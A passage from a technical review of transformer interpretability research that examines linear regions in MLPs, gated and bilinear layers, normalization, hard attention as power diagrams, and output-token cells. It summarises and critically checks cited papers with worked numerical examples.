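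More recent work suggests that the choice between the two smooth functions matters little. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) replaced GELU with SiLU in small gated transformers trained on three artificial tasks. Accuracy was the same on two tasks, but on modular addition, one of five SiLU runs with an ordinary gated MLP failed to learn the task. The main findings about how the models worked were nearly unchanged. For example, when all MLPs were removed, models that route tokens among several MLPs kept 18.8 percentage points more accuracy than models with a single MLP when using SiLU, and 18.7 points more when using GELU.

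### Replacing an MLP with one linear map

Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, went further and removed the activation function. For one layer at a time, Balogh recorded the MLP's inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, fitted a single affine map to them by regression, and replaced the MLP with that map. The table gives the increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for the least and most affected of the layers tested.

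| Model | Layers tested | Smallest increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | 8.6% | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | 3.1% | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | 7.4% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | 1.9% | 513.2% |

The missing GPT-2 Medium layer is the first, where Balogh describes the damage as catastrophic. Balogh writes that every model has middle layers where the damage is less than 4%, but the table contradicts this for two of the Pythia models.

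In most layers of GPT-2, then, differences between the local affine maps matter little for average performance. Balogh's explanation is that GELU is nearly linear over most of its range. That can't be the whole reason, since ReLU is exactly linear on each side of zero and the difficulty is that the two sides have different slopes. A better starting point is that a single straight line fits each function fairly well. If the input z is standard normal, the best line accounts for about 73% of the variance of ReLU's output and 72% of GELU's, so smoothness makes almost no difference to the fit. The residual stream also carries information past the MLP, so replacing a layer may do little harm because its output matters little. Deleting each MLP would have shown how much of the result has this cause, but Balogh doesn't compare the linear maps with pruning.

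Replacing the MLPs in several layers with linear maps was harder. Doing this in twelve middle layers of GPT-2 Medium at once raised perplexity by 246%. Balogh then replaced only four and trained the rest of the model on more Wikipedia text, which eventually brought perplexity 13.5% below the original. Ordinary training without any replacement lowered it by 14.8%, which weakens Balogh's conclusion that the nonlinear MLPs in these layers were harmful. A version that mixed the linear map with the original MLP lowered perplexity by 17.3%, but its perplexity on LAMBADA rose by 19.7%, so some of the gain came from specialising in Wikipedia.

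Nonlinearity also matters very little for most tokens but a great deal for a few, which the average increase in loss doesn't show. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the linear map raised the loss by 0.003 for the median token but by at least 0.45 for the worst 5%, which means that the model gave the correct next token at least a third less probability.

Balogh looked for areas of activation space where the linear map was reliably good or bad. In each of three layers, k-means divided the MLP's inputs into 20 clusters, and every cluster contained both inputs where the linear map worked well and inputs where it worked badly. Token identity didn't help either, since lists of tokens that needed the full MLP in one set of texts had almost no predictive value in another. These results count against a simple division of the space into a few linear and a few nonlinear zones. They don't rule out a finer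 pattern, because 20 clusters are very coarse for a layer of 4,096 units, and Balogh didn't group the inputs by which units were on.

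## What gated MLPs such as SwiGLU do to the regions

GPT-2's MLPs apply GELU to a single projection of their input, and GELU's smoothness blurs the borders between regions. Most newer open-weight models multiply two projections together, which makes the function inside each region curved, even where the borders are sharp.

### The gated layer

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested MLPs of the form

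W_down·(φ(W_gate·x) ⊙ (W_up·x))

where φ is an activation function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each hidden unit has two sets of input weights. One gives its gate preactivation g, the other gives its value v, and the unit outputs φ(g)·v. The original gated linear unit (GLU), from *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (2016), used a sigmoid for φ. Shazeer tried other functions and cut the number of hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048, so that the third weight matrix would not add parameters. The table gives the log-perplexity on a task of filling in missing text, where lower is better.

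| Layer | Unit's output | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU(g) | 1.677 |
| GELU | GELU(g) | 1.679 |
| GLU | σ(g)·v | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | g·v | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | ReLU(g)·v | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | SiLU(g)·v | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | GELU(g)·v | 1.633 |

Every gated layer did better than every ungated one. Even the bilinear layer, which has no activation function, beat ReLU and GELU. Shazeer does not explain why.

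SwiGLU is now the most widely used gated layer in language models, according to *Prox* (2026), which names Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2. Google's Gemma models use GEGLU.

### Sharp borders and curved pieces

ReGLU isolates the effect of multiplication because its gates use ReLU instead of a smooth activation. The gates form an ordinary ReLU layer, so they divide the input space into convex regions with flat sides that still form a power diagram, and the values add no borders. Within a region, each active unit outputs the product of its gate g and value v, which are both affine functions of x, so the layer's output is quadratic in x.

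However, a ReGLU unit does not always output the larger of its two pieces. With g = 1 and v = −2, it outputs −2 even though its other piece is 0. The max-affine and tropical descriptions therefore apply to the gates but not to the layer's output.

Gating also changes the bend at a border. When a ReLU unit in a single layer switches on, the slope changes by the same amount everywhere along its hyperplane. With a ReGLU unit, the change in slope is proportional to v, so it varies along the hyperplane and disappears where v is zero.

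Squared ReLU, which outputs ReLU(z)², is the special case of ReGLU in which the gate and value weights are the same. The gate g and value v are therefore both zero on the border, so the curvature jumps there but the slope doesn't. *Primer* (2021) found squared ReLU to be the most effective of several changes to a transformer, and better than the gated layers it was compared with.

Squaring the ReLUs h1 and h2 in the seven-region network curves part of the border in the next layer. The border of h3, where h1 + h2 = 1, is still horizontal to the left of x1 = 0 and vertical below x2 = 0. Between them, the diagonal piece becomes a quarter of the circle x1² + x2² = 1, which joins the two straight pieces without a corner. There are still seven regions, but the one where all three units are on is no longer convex. It contains (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) but not their midpoint, (0.55, 0.55).

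With ReGLU, a region can consist of separate parts. Suppose a network with one input has a first-layer unit h = ReLU(x)·(x − 2) and a second-layer gate with preactivation h + 0.5. For positive x, the first gate is on, and the second is on below about 0.29, off between 0.29 and 1.71, and on above 1.71. The region with the pattern "on, on" therefore consists of two separate intervals.

Testing whether an activation pattern occurs also becomes harder. A linear program can test this in a ReLU network, but the second layer of a ReGLU network adds quadratic inequalities, and deciding whether a set of quadratic inequalities has a solution is NP-hard in general. The degree of the polynomials can double with each further layer, so it could exceed four billion after 32 layers, even without attention.

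SwiGLU loses both the linearity within regions and the sharp borders between them. By the argument that ruled out linear regions for GELU, a SwiGLU layer that is exactly quadratic on any region must be quadratic everywhere. ReGLU, which replaces SiLU with ReLU and has sharp borders, approximates SwiGLU well only where the gate pre-activations are far from zero, just as ReLU approximates SiLU well only for inputs far from zero.

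### What doubling the input does

If a gated hidden unit without biases has a gate preactivation of 1 and a value of 2, a ReGLU unit outputs 1·2 = 2. Doubling the input doubles both factors, so the output quadruples to 2·4 = 8, whereas the output of an active ReLU unit without a bias would only double. The output of a SwiGLU unit rises from 0.731·2 = 1.46 to 1.762·4 = 7.05, nearly five times as much, because SiLU more than doubles when the gate preactivation goes from 1 to 2.

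In a ReLU network, strengthening a feature has a proportional effect until some unit switches, but in a gated network the effect can be disproportionate even if no gate changes sign.

### Freezing the gates

A gated layer can still be written as a linear map for one chosen input. One calculates the gate activations φ(g) at that input, puts them on the diagonal of a matrix, and treats them as constants:

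W_down·diag(φ(g))·W_up

If the layer has no biases, multiplying this matrix by the input gives exactly the layer's output. The match holds only at that input, as with the gate description of GELU. Golden freezes the gates in the same way to build linear maps of whole language models.

The frozen map is not the derivative, because changing the input also changes the gates. *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the Jacobian of a SwiGLU layer as

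W_down·(diag(φ(g))·W_up + diag(v ⊙ φ′(g))·W_gate)

The first term is the frozen map, and the second describes how the input affects the gates. The table shows what each matrix predicts when the example's input grows by 10%, with an ordinary ReLU unit for comparison.

| Unit | Output before | Frozen-gate prediction | Jacobian prediction | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
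| ReGLU | 2 | 2.20 | 2.40 | 2.42 |
| SwiGLU | 1.46 | 1.61 | 1.79 | 1.82 |

Freezing the gates also affects how the output is attributed to the inputs. Suppose a ReGLU unit has gate ReLU(x1) and value x2, so that it outputs 2 at (1, 2). Freezing the gate gives the linear map (0, 1), which attributes the whole output to x2. Freezing the value instead gives (2, 0), which attributes it all to x1. Both maps reproduce the output exactly, so an exact match doesn't show which inputs were responsible for an output that needed both. The Jacobian is the sum of the two maps, (2, 1), and multiplying it by the input gives 4, twice the actual output.

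### What gate signs can show

In a ReGLU layer, the signs of the gates identify the region. They don't determine whether a unit with an open gate adds its output vector to the residual stream or subtracts it, because that depends on the sign of the value. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, examined the weights of 12 models and found that most units have nearly perpendicular gate and value weights. In some of these units, both directions detect the same concept. For example, if the gate is x1 and the value is x2, a ReGLU unit is positive only when both are positive. It is therefore positive on a quarter of the plane, compared with half for an ordinary ReLU unit.

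In a SwiGLU layer, a unit still produces output when its gate is closed (has a negative preactivation). With g = −1 and v = 2, the unit outputs −0.54, which is opposite in sign to its output at g = 1 and more than a third as large. Gerstner and Schütze describe a unit in OLMo-7B that usually counteracts the prediction "again". On the word "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, its gate is slightly negative and the unit reinforces "again" instead. They chose examples that were easy to interpret, so this one shows that the mechanism exists but not how common it is.

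*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) measured the combined effect in ten gated models. Between 62% and 83% of gates were closed at a typical token. Many units have output weights that point roughly along their value weights, so they strengthen what they read when the gate is open and weaken it slightly when the gate is closed. The weakening adds up because so many gates are closed. On average, a gated MLP counteracted a direction in the residual stream by 15% to 46% of its size, although it amplified some directions.

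The models depend on this leakage. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan set the output of every closed gate to zero, the models stopped working properly. They then gradually removed the leakage from Qwen2.5-0.5B while training it further. The model adapted, but its loss ended 0.165 nats higher than that of a copy trained the same way with leakage. Small models trained from scratch without leakage did just as well as those trained with it, with a loss of 3.439 compared with 3.441. A network may not need leaky gates if it never learns to use them, so training with ReGLU could give exact regions with little increase in loss. However, these small models had only 51 million parameters, and the comparison used two runs of each kind.

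*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* reports that setting only the negative preactivations of selected units to zero sharply reduced scores on grammar tests and had less effect on other tasks.

Gate signs, like the on/off states of ReLU units, can change without much effect. Dam and Gopalakrishnan removed the previous layer's contribution from an MLP's input, which flipped the signs of 9% to 13% of the gates. The units with flipped gates accounted for only 3.4% to 6.0% of the total activation.

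The values may matter more than the gates for some purposes. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) studied how MLPs weaken a signal for truth in small language models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, replacing the gate activations with their average over a pair of inputs raised the accuracy measure for reading this signal by 0.040, and doing the same to the values raised it by 0.089. The values had the larger effect in every model tested. On this one task, a description of the gate pattern alone would omit most of what caused the change.

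### Signs in ungated networks

The results for signs are much stronger in image classifiers without gated MLPs. *The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified images by comparing only the signs in the last hidden layer, and in large enough networks this was about as accurate as the network itself. It worked with SiLU and GELU as well as ReLU. Replacing every magnitude in a ResNet-18 with a random number while keeping the original signs left accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 93% to 95%. Flipping 20% of the signs reduced it to about chance.

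The two interventions differ in severity. Göring and colleagues restored the correct signs at every layer after randomising the magnitudes, so information about the image kept re-entering the network. Flipping the sign of a large SiLU output creates a value far below SiLU's minimum of about −0.28, which may cause part of the collapse. Göring and colleagues suggest that the importance of signs could explain the popularity of gated activations, but they didn't test language models. In a gated MLP, the sign of a unit's output depends on the value as well as the gate, so a gate pattern isn't the same kind of code as the sign patterns they studied.

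### Units with two directions

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treat each gated unit as two features, one for positive outputs and one for negative. When a unit is strongly active, it is close to the product g·v, which can be rewritten as

g·v = ¼(g + v)² − ¼(g − v)²

If the gate and value weight vectors have the same length, the unit's output is therefore most positive along their sum and most negative along their difference.

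They compared these features with transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP. Keeping only the most active units and correcting the result with one learned linear map preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoders did. However, it reproduced the MLP's output less accurately. In the later layers of many models, about half or more of the transcoders' activity came from features that closely matched a single unit.

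A unit's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but examples from its full range were less consistent. This resembles the polytope lens's idea that a direction's meaning can depend on its strength. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a unit's activations formed several coherent clusters, but they didn't test whether region borders separate the clusters.

### Bilinear layers

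Removing the activation function leaves a bilinear layer, whose units output g·v. No gates switch, so there are no borders and one quadratic function covers the whole input space. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed using such layers because they are nonlinear but much easier to analyse. They also fit into the framework that Elhage and colleagues developed for transformers without MLPs.

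Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, turned this proposal into a method. Choose an output direction, such as the score for one class. Without biases, the layer's output along that direction is xᵀQx, where the symmetric matrix Q depends only on the weights. Its eigenvectors q_i and eigenvalues λ_i split the output into separate terms:

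xᵀQx = λ1·(q1·x)² + λ2·(q2·x)² + …

For the product x1·x2, the eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 1/2 and −1/2. At (1, 2), their terms are 9/4 and −1/4, which add up to the product, 2. A layer with 768 inputs has at most 768 such terms for each output direction, whereas a ReLU layer of that width can have an enormous number of regions.

In classifiers trained on MNIST, only a few eigenvalues were large. Their eigenvectors resembled strokes or whole digits, and keeping only a handful per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The weights can also reveal an unknown rule. When Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network to recognise images similar to a hidden target or to its negative, the leading eigenvector showed the target.

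For language models, they used sparse autoencoders to choose the output directions. In a small model trained on children's stories, they found a feature that promotes words like "good" after "not" when the context would otherwise suggest "bad". Two eigenvectors captured the main interaction, and an approximation based on them had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation.

This example was hand-picked, but across three models, most features had a correlation above 0.75 with an approximation that used two eigenvectors. These correlations cover only inputs where the feature was active, and a correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variance unexplained. The result also depends on how long the autoencoder is trained. Training one for 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error hardly changed. Eigenvectors also have to be perpendicular,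 so they may not match features in superposition.

Bilinear layers performed slightly worse than SwiGLU. In six-layer models trained on the same data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. SwiGLU needed 6% less training data to reach the same loss, but with equal training time the difference almost disappeared. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses SwiGLU, by gradually replacing SiLU with a linear function during 400 million tokens of further training. Its loss ended about 0.05 above that of a copy trained without the change. These experiments don't show whether the gap stays small in the largest models.

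*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) avoids retraining by approximating an existing MLP with a quadratic function, which has the same kind of eigenvectors. These eigenvectors describe the approximation, so how well they describe the original MLP depends on how closely the approximation fits it.

Stacking bilinear layers raises the degree of the polynomial, just as stacking ReGLU layers does, and writing out all its coefficients soon becomes impossible. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) avoids this by storing the polynomial as a tree of smaller weight tensors, one set for each layer. This lets us compare whole bilinear transformers through their weights, without listing regions or running the models on data.

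## Regions inside a whole transformer

Besides MLPs, a transformer has attention, normalization, and an output layer that turns the final residual stream vector into a score for every token. Even if every MLP used ReLU, the whole model would have linear regions only if these other parts were piecewise affine too.

### Residual connections and normalization

If an MLP computes Ax + c on some region, the residual connection adds x, so the block computes the affine map (A + I)x + c there, where I is the identity matrix. The connection adds the same I on both sides of every border. This leaves the difference between neighbouring maps unchanged, so the connection cannot create or remove a border.

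Normalization is not piecewise affine. RMS normalization, which Llama models use, divides a vector x by the root mean square of its d entries:

n = √d · x / ‖x‖

Every normalized vector n has length √d. The model then multiplies each entry by a learned number, but the next weight matrix can absorb this step. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the entries. That subtraction is linear, so the nonlinear part is the same.

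The preactivation of an MLP unit that reads n is

w·n + b = √d · ‖w‖ · cos θ + b

where θ is the angle between x and the unit's weight vector w. If the bias is zero, the unit switches where w·x = 0, which is a flat hyperplane through the origin of the residual stream. Many open-weight models have no biases in these layers, as Golden notes. With a bias, the unit switches at a fixed angle from w, so its border is a cone with its tip at the origin. If the bias is larger in size than √d · ‖w‖, the unit never switches.

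Suppose a unit has the weights and bias of h3, (1, 1) and −1, and its input is a vector with two entries that has been normalized. If θ is the vector's angle from the direction (1, 1), the unit switches where cos θ = 1/2, so it is on for every vector within 60 degrees of that direction. Before normalization, the vectors for which it is off cover the other 240 degrees. This set isn't convex, because it contains (2, −1) and (−1, 2) but not their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5).

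In high dimensions the cone is almost flat. With 768 entries and a bias of −‖w‖, the unit switches at 87.9 degrees instead of 90. Nearly all random directions are close to perpendicular to w, so this small difference reduces the share of random directions that turn the unit on from 50% without a bias to about 16%.

A ReLU MLP is still affine in n on each region, but not in x. For example, along the line x2 = 1, the first entry of n is 1 at x1 = 1, 1.26 at x1 = 2 and 1.34 at x1 = 3. Equal steps in x produce shrinking steps in n, even if no unit switches.

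### Scaling a vector and adding to it

Because each MLP's input is normalized, the borders between its linear regions are hyperplanes through the origin or cones. Both consist of whole rays from the origin, so changing a vector's length before normalization never moves it across a border. This is close to the property that, in Sharkey's argument, makes polytopes behave like directions.

LayerNorm maps v and 5v to the same point, so the MLP gives the same output for both. A 2023 LessWrong post, *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, uses this fact to dispute a prediction by Black and colleagues that one direction can pass through several regions with different meanings. The post calls a direction "monosemantic" if the MLP applies a single affine map along it, which is a weaker condition than having a single meaning a person could name.

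A commenter pointed out, and the post's author agreed, that the result also covers only a residual stream that contains only the one direction. In practice a feature's direction is added to many others, so strengthening it rotates the total. The unit with the 60-degree cone is off at (2, −1) and stays off however much that vector grows. Adding 1 along the second axis gives (2, 0), which turns the unit on. The author suggested gradually rotating a normalized vector towards a feature's direction and measuring how smoothly the MLP's output changes. If it changed smoothly, researchers could mostly ignore the borders.

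The property also doesn't extend from one MLP to the next. Suppose the first MLP adds (0, 1) to the input (1, 0), giving (1, 1). It also adds (0, 1) to (3, 0), because the two inputs have the same direction, giving (3, 1). A unit in the second MLP with weights (−1, 2) and no bias is on for (1, 1) and off for (3, 1). Tripling the model's input therefore leaves the first MLP's activation pattern unchanged but switches off a unit in the second. In the space of original inputs, the second unit's border is generally curved and needn't pass through the origin.

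*Re-Examining LayerNorm*, a 2022 post from the AI company Conjecture, describes this effect as bending the boundaries of polytopes. It also shows that normalization can serve as an activation function. Shifting a set of points and then normalizing them can fold the set, so that opposite extremes end up together. Networks with normalization as their only nonlinearity learned to classify MNIST digits and to separate two interlocking spirals. These networks have no units that switch on and off, so an activation pattern would give no information about how they work.

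One way around the problem is to remove normalization. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports doing this by fine-tuning every GPT-2 model, which increased cross-entropy loss by only 0.03 for the largest, GPT-2 XL. Removing LayerNorm makes some analyses exact. However, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that it didn't improve attribution patching in GPT-2 Small, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing one activation with another. The main sources of error are therefore likely to be the MLPs and the softmax in attention.

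### Why attention has no linear regions

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's vector. The score of token j for token i is the inner product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of their dimension. Softmax turns token i's scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. The head then outputs the weighted average of the values for token i.

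Each step in an attention head moves it further from an affine map. The scores multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, softmax is smooth and nonlinear, and the attention weights multiply values that also depend on the input. A change to one token can also change how much every other token contributes.

Replacing softmax with a hard choice of the highest-scoring token would bring back sharp borders, but they would be curved. For example, if the query is (x1, 1) and the two keys are (x2, 0) and (0, 1), the scores are x1·x2 and 1, so the choice changes along the hyperbola x1·x2 = 1. On each side of it, the head outputs one token's value, which is a linear function of that token's vector. This differs from a layer of ReGLU units, which has flat borders and curved pieces.

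### What to hold fixed

Linear regions return if one holds enough of the model fixed. The table assumes that the MLPs use plain ReLU.

| Held fixed | What varies | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Everything outside one MLP | The MLP's normalized input | The exact regions of that MLP |
| Attention weights and normalization factors | All the tokens' vectors | A piecewise affine network that matches the model at one input |
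| A single token, with normalization removed | That token's vector | Exact regions for the whole model |
| Keys and values, with a hard choice of token | One query | A power diagram for each head |

Studying one MLP alone, as in most of the language model experiments in earlier sections, is the safest choice, but it can't show how a region in one layer relates to a region in another.

Freezing the attention weights, as Elhage and colleagues and Golden did, keeps the layers connected. Frozen attention is a fixed linear mixture of the tokens' values, so it preserves linear regions, but it leaves out changes in where a head attends. Suppose two tokens have the values 1 and 0 and equal scores, so the head outputs 0.5. If the first token's score rises by 2 and the values stay the same, the real head's output rises to 0.88, while the frozen head still outputs 0.5. Freezing the normalization factor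 instead adds a change that the real model doesn't have. Doubling the residual stream's vector doubles the MLP's input in the frozen version but leaves it unchanged in the real model.

### Hard attention and power diagrams

Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, count regions for a model with hard attention. They divide each score by a temperature τ and let τ approach zero, so that softmax puts all its weight on the highest score. They also fix the keys and let only one query vary. This is close to what happens when the last token changes in a language model like GPT-2. Earlier tokens can't attend to it, so their keys stay the same, although its own key would still change.

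The inner product of a query q with a key k is largest for the key with the smallest ‖q − k‖² − ‖k‖². Each head therefore divides the space of queries into a power diagram, with the keys as centres and their squared lengths as weights. Within a cell, the output is the value of the selected token, so it jumps at the borders, unlike the output of a ReLU network. If all the keys have the same length, the selected key is the one closest in direction to the query.

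Some tokens can never have the highest attention score for a nonzero query. With the keys (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, −2) and (0.5, 0.5), the last key lies inside the triangle formed by the others, so at least one of them scores higher for every nonzero query. For the query (1, 1), the last key scores 1 while the first two score 2. A term inside a Newton polytope is redundant for the same reason when all the constants are equal.

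A layer with H heads overlays H diagrams. With N tokens, each head has at most N cells, so there are at most N^H combinations. The number of dimensions, d, also limits the count. All the borders pass through the origin, so every cell is a cone, and counting cones is like counting pieces of a sphere with d − 1 dimensions. In the plane, for example, two heads with three tokens each have six border rays in total, so they make at most six regions, even though there are nine combinations of winners.

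Su and Liu prove that the maximum number of regions in a model with L layers grows with the number of tokens as

N^(min(H, d−1)·L)

when H, d, L and the width of the MLPs are fixed. For the upper limit they assume that no layer collapses a region onto a later border. To show that a model can reach this rate, they construct one that folds its input, much as the tent network does. The heads send different parts of the input space to different tokens, the residual connection moves a small box from each part to the same place, and the MLP stretches the boxes back to full size. The next layer can then divide all of them at once.

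They offer the result as a reason to use several heads. With 512 tokens and a width of 512, one head has at most 512 cells, while eight narrower heads with the same total number of parameters have at most 512^8, or about 5 × 10^21. As with MLPs, this maximum is a poor guide to what a trained model does. The growth rate also omits a factor from the MLPs that doesn't depend on N. For a model shaped like the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads and room for 1,024 tokens, the formula gives 2^1440. The maximum for a single ReLU layer of that model's size was about 2^2487, so the MLPs could still account for most of the regions.

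Su and Liu leave normalization out of the model because it isn't piecewise affine. Gu, Yang and Zhou also omit it in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026). They show that three transformer blocks can approximate a layer of maxout units as closely as desired, with attention taking the maximum and the MLPs supplying the affine maps. Transformers can therefore approximate functions whose number of linear regions grows exponentially with depth.

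### How far softmax is from the limit

Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the token with the largest weight is the same at every temperature. In this sense, the cells of the power diagram exist in an ordinary transformer. The temperature changes how much the output depends on which token has the largest weight.

Su and Liu bound the difference. If the winning score leads every other by at least δ, the head's output differs from the winner's value by at most

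D · (N − 1) · e^(−δ/τ)

where D is the largest distance between the winner's value and any other token's. With the usual scaled scores, τ is 1. The bound falls quickly as the lead grows, but it also grows with the number of tokens. For 1,000 tokens, the lead must be about 11.5 to guarantee an error below 1% of D. With a lead of 2, the winner could receive as little as 0.7% of the attention, and its value would say almost nothing about the output.

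The approximation therefore works for heads that concentrate on one token and fails for heads that average over many. Su and Liu also bound the output's derivatives, so deep inside a cell, both the output and its slope are close to those of hard attention. Determining how much of a trained model this covers would require measuring the leads of its heads on real text.

### A cell for every output token

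Ma and Wolfinger start from the output layer. It gives token j the score W_j·z + b_j, where z is the final vector, W_j the token's output weights and b_j its bias. The vectors for which token j scores highest form its cell in the layer's power diagram. Ma and Wolfinger propose this cell as the definition of a concept, and define a category such as "pet" as the union of several cells.

These regions are exact in a real language model, whatever activation function its MLPs use. If the output layer has no biases, every region is a cone, so multiplying the final vector by a positive number doesn't move it to another region. But each region only contains the final vectors for which the model predicts a particular word. This is narrower than a concept, because a model may use a concept without being about to name it.

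Ma and Wolfinger use the centres and weights of the cells to look for hierarchies, such as "animal" above "dog". Their domination score is the difference between two cells' weights minus the squared distance between their centres. They state that a positive score means that one cell contains the other, but this is wrong because different cells of a power diagram don't overlap. For example, suppose the final vector is a single number z, and two tokens without biases have output weights 2 and 1. The first token has a positive score over the second, yet the second wins whenever z is negative. The score also isn't determined by the cells, since adding the same vector to every token's output weights can change which tokens dominate which without changing any cell or prediction.

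It may still be a useful heuristic. In 16 tests on four models, its accuracy at recognising members of a category ranged from 45% to 98%. It was above 95% in all four tests on Gemma-3-270M, but it did worse than its random baseline in two tests on other models. It beat an existing method in most tests, although Ma and Wolfinger had to approximate that method because its attribute data weren't public.

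They also tested whether cells separate categories better than other definitions of a concept do. Each definition gives a different representation of a word's token, and they trained linear classifiers on each representation to tell animals from plants, and events from kinds of cognition. The table gives the error rates. "Whitened vectors" are output weights rescaled to remove correlations, and "hidden vectors" are final hidden states.

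| Model | Categories | Whitened vectors | Hidden vectors | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Animal, plant | 12.1% | 14.5% | 11.1% |
| Phi-2 | Event, cognition | 21.3% | 19.2% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Animal, plant | 8.7% | 14.8% | 10.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Event, cognition | 21.8% | 22.6% | 20.6% |
| Pythia-70M | Animal, plant | 16.7% | 19.6% | 17.9% |
| Pythia-70M | Event, cognition | 24.1% | 25.1% | 19.3% |
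| Gemma-3-270M | Animal, plant | 10.1% | 12.0% | 12.8% |
| Gemma-3-270M | Event, cognition | 23.7% | 24.2% | 19.8% |

Cells had the lowest error in five of the eight comparisons, but in three of those the margin was about one percentage point. The standard deviation between runs was two points or more throughout, and over five points for animals and plants in Phi-2.

Even the clearer wins may have nothing to do with regions. Ma and Wolfinger represent a cell by its centre and one extra coordinate, the centre's squared length minus the cell's weight, which equals −b_j under their formulas. They note that most current models have no output biases. In such a model, the extra coordinate is 0 for every token, so the classifier receives only the output weights divided by two, and the comparison is between raw and whitened weights.

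### From output cells to hidden layers

Ma and Wolfinger carry the cells back to earlier layers by proving a theorem about a transformer with a single-token input. Because there is only one token, each head gives it an attention weight of 1, so attention becomes a linear map. If the MLPs are piecewise linear, the whole model is too, and every layer's space divides into linear regions. For smooth activations, they rely on their ε-approximation.

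The theorem's formulas contain no normalization. According to an appendix remark, RMS normalization isn't affine but keeps vectors in the regions that the earlier computations established. That is true, but the map on those regions is no longer affine, and the borders of later layers become curved. The exact result therefore holds only for transformers without normalization, so it doesn't apply to any of the language models in the experiments.

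Ma and Wolfinger then label each region with the token the model would output if the rest of the model ran on a vector from that region with no other tokens present. A linear region may have to be divided further so that each piece has a single label, because the highest-scoring token can change within the region even though no unit switches on or off. In a real prompt, attention to other tokens shifts the vector at each layer and can move it into a region with a different label. Ma and Wolfinger describe the model's computation as a flow through fixed regions, interrupted by these shifts.

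### A lens that switches off the context

This description leads to the Geometric Lens, a method for decoding hidden states. To decode a token's vector at some layer, the method sets that token's attention to itself to 1 and its attention to all other tokens to 0 in every later layer, then runs the rest of the model and reads off the predicted token. It is compared with two older methods, the logit lens and Patchscopes. The logit lens applies the output layer to the hidden vector, skipping the layers in between. Patchscopes inserts the vector into a different prompt and runs the model from there.

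For the prompt "The capital of France is", the Geometric Lens showed "Paris" without a leading space as Phi-2's top prediction at around layers 20 to 25. The correct continuation, "Paris" with a leading space, became the top prediction in the last layers. Neither of the other methods showed this switch. Ma and Wolfinger suggest that the model retrieves the fact before it determines the form of the word.

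They then tried misleading prompts, such as one that describes a fictional world where Marseille and Lyon have swapped names and then asks which city the Louvre is in. In most cases, the models named one of the two irrelevant cities more than 90% of the time. Ma and Wolfinger instead decoded the vector at layer 20 and counted how often it gave the right city. The table averages their results for Paris, London and Berlin, with 100 facts about each.

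| Model | Normal output | Logit lens | Patchscopes | Geometric Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0% | 7% | 31% | 45% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12% | 25% | 25% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 19% | 24% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 9% | 2% | 26% |

The Geometric Lens had the best result, or tied for it, for every city and model. It was still wrong more than half the time on average, and for London in Gemma-2-9B it was right in 6% of cases. The choice of layer may explain some of the variation. Ma and Wolfinger picked layer 20 after looking at Phi-2, which has 32 layers. Layer 20 is near the end of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and just before the middle of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42.

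A simple explanation for the improvement is that the misleading city names reach the last token through attention in the later layers. The lens blocks that route, so a fact already present at layer 20 can reach the output. Blocking attention only to the misleading names could test this explanation. If it is correct, the improvement is useful evidence about where the interference happens, but not about regions. The lens runs the original model, with its normalization and smooth activations, and neither computes regions nor depends on describing the network in terms of polytopes.

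Ma and Wolfinger argue that the lens gives a hidden vector's true meaning, since the model itself determines the answer. But a vector also carries information that attention passes to later tokens, and the lens can't show this because it gives only the next token predicted from the vector's own position. Later layers may also behave unusually without context, since the model trained under that condition only on the first token of a text.
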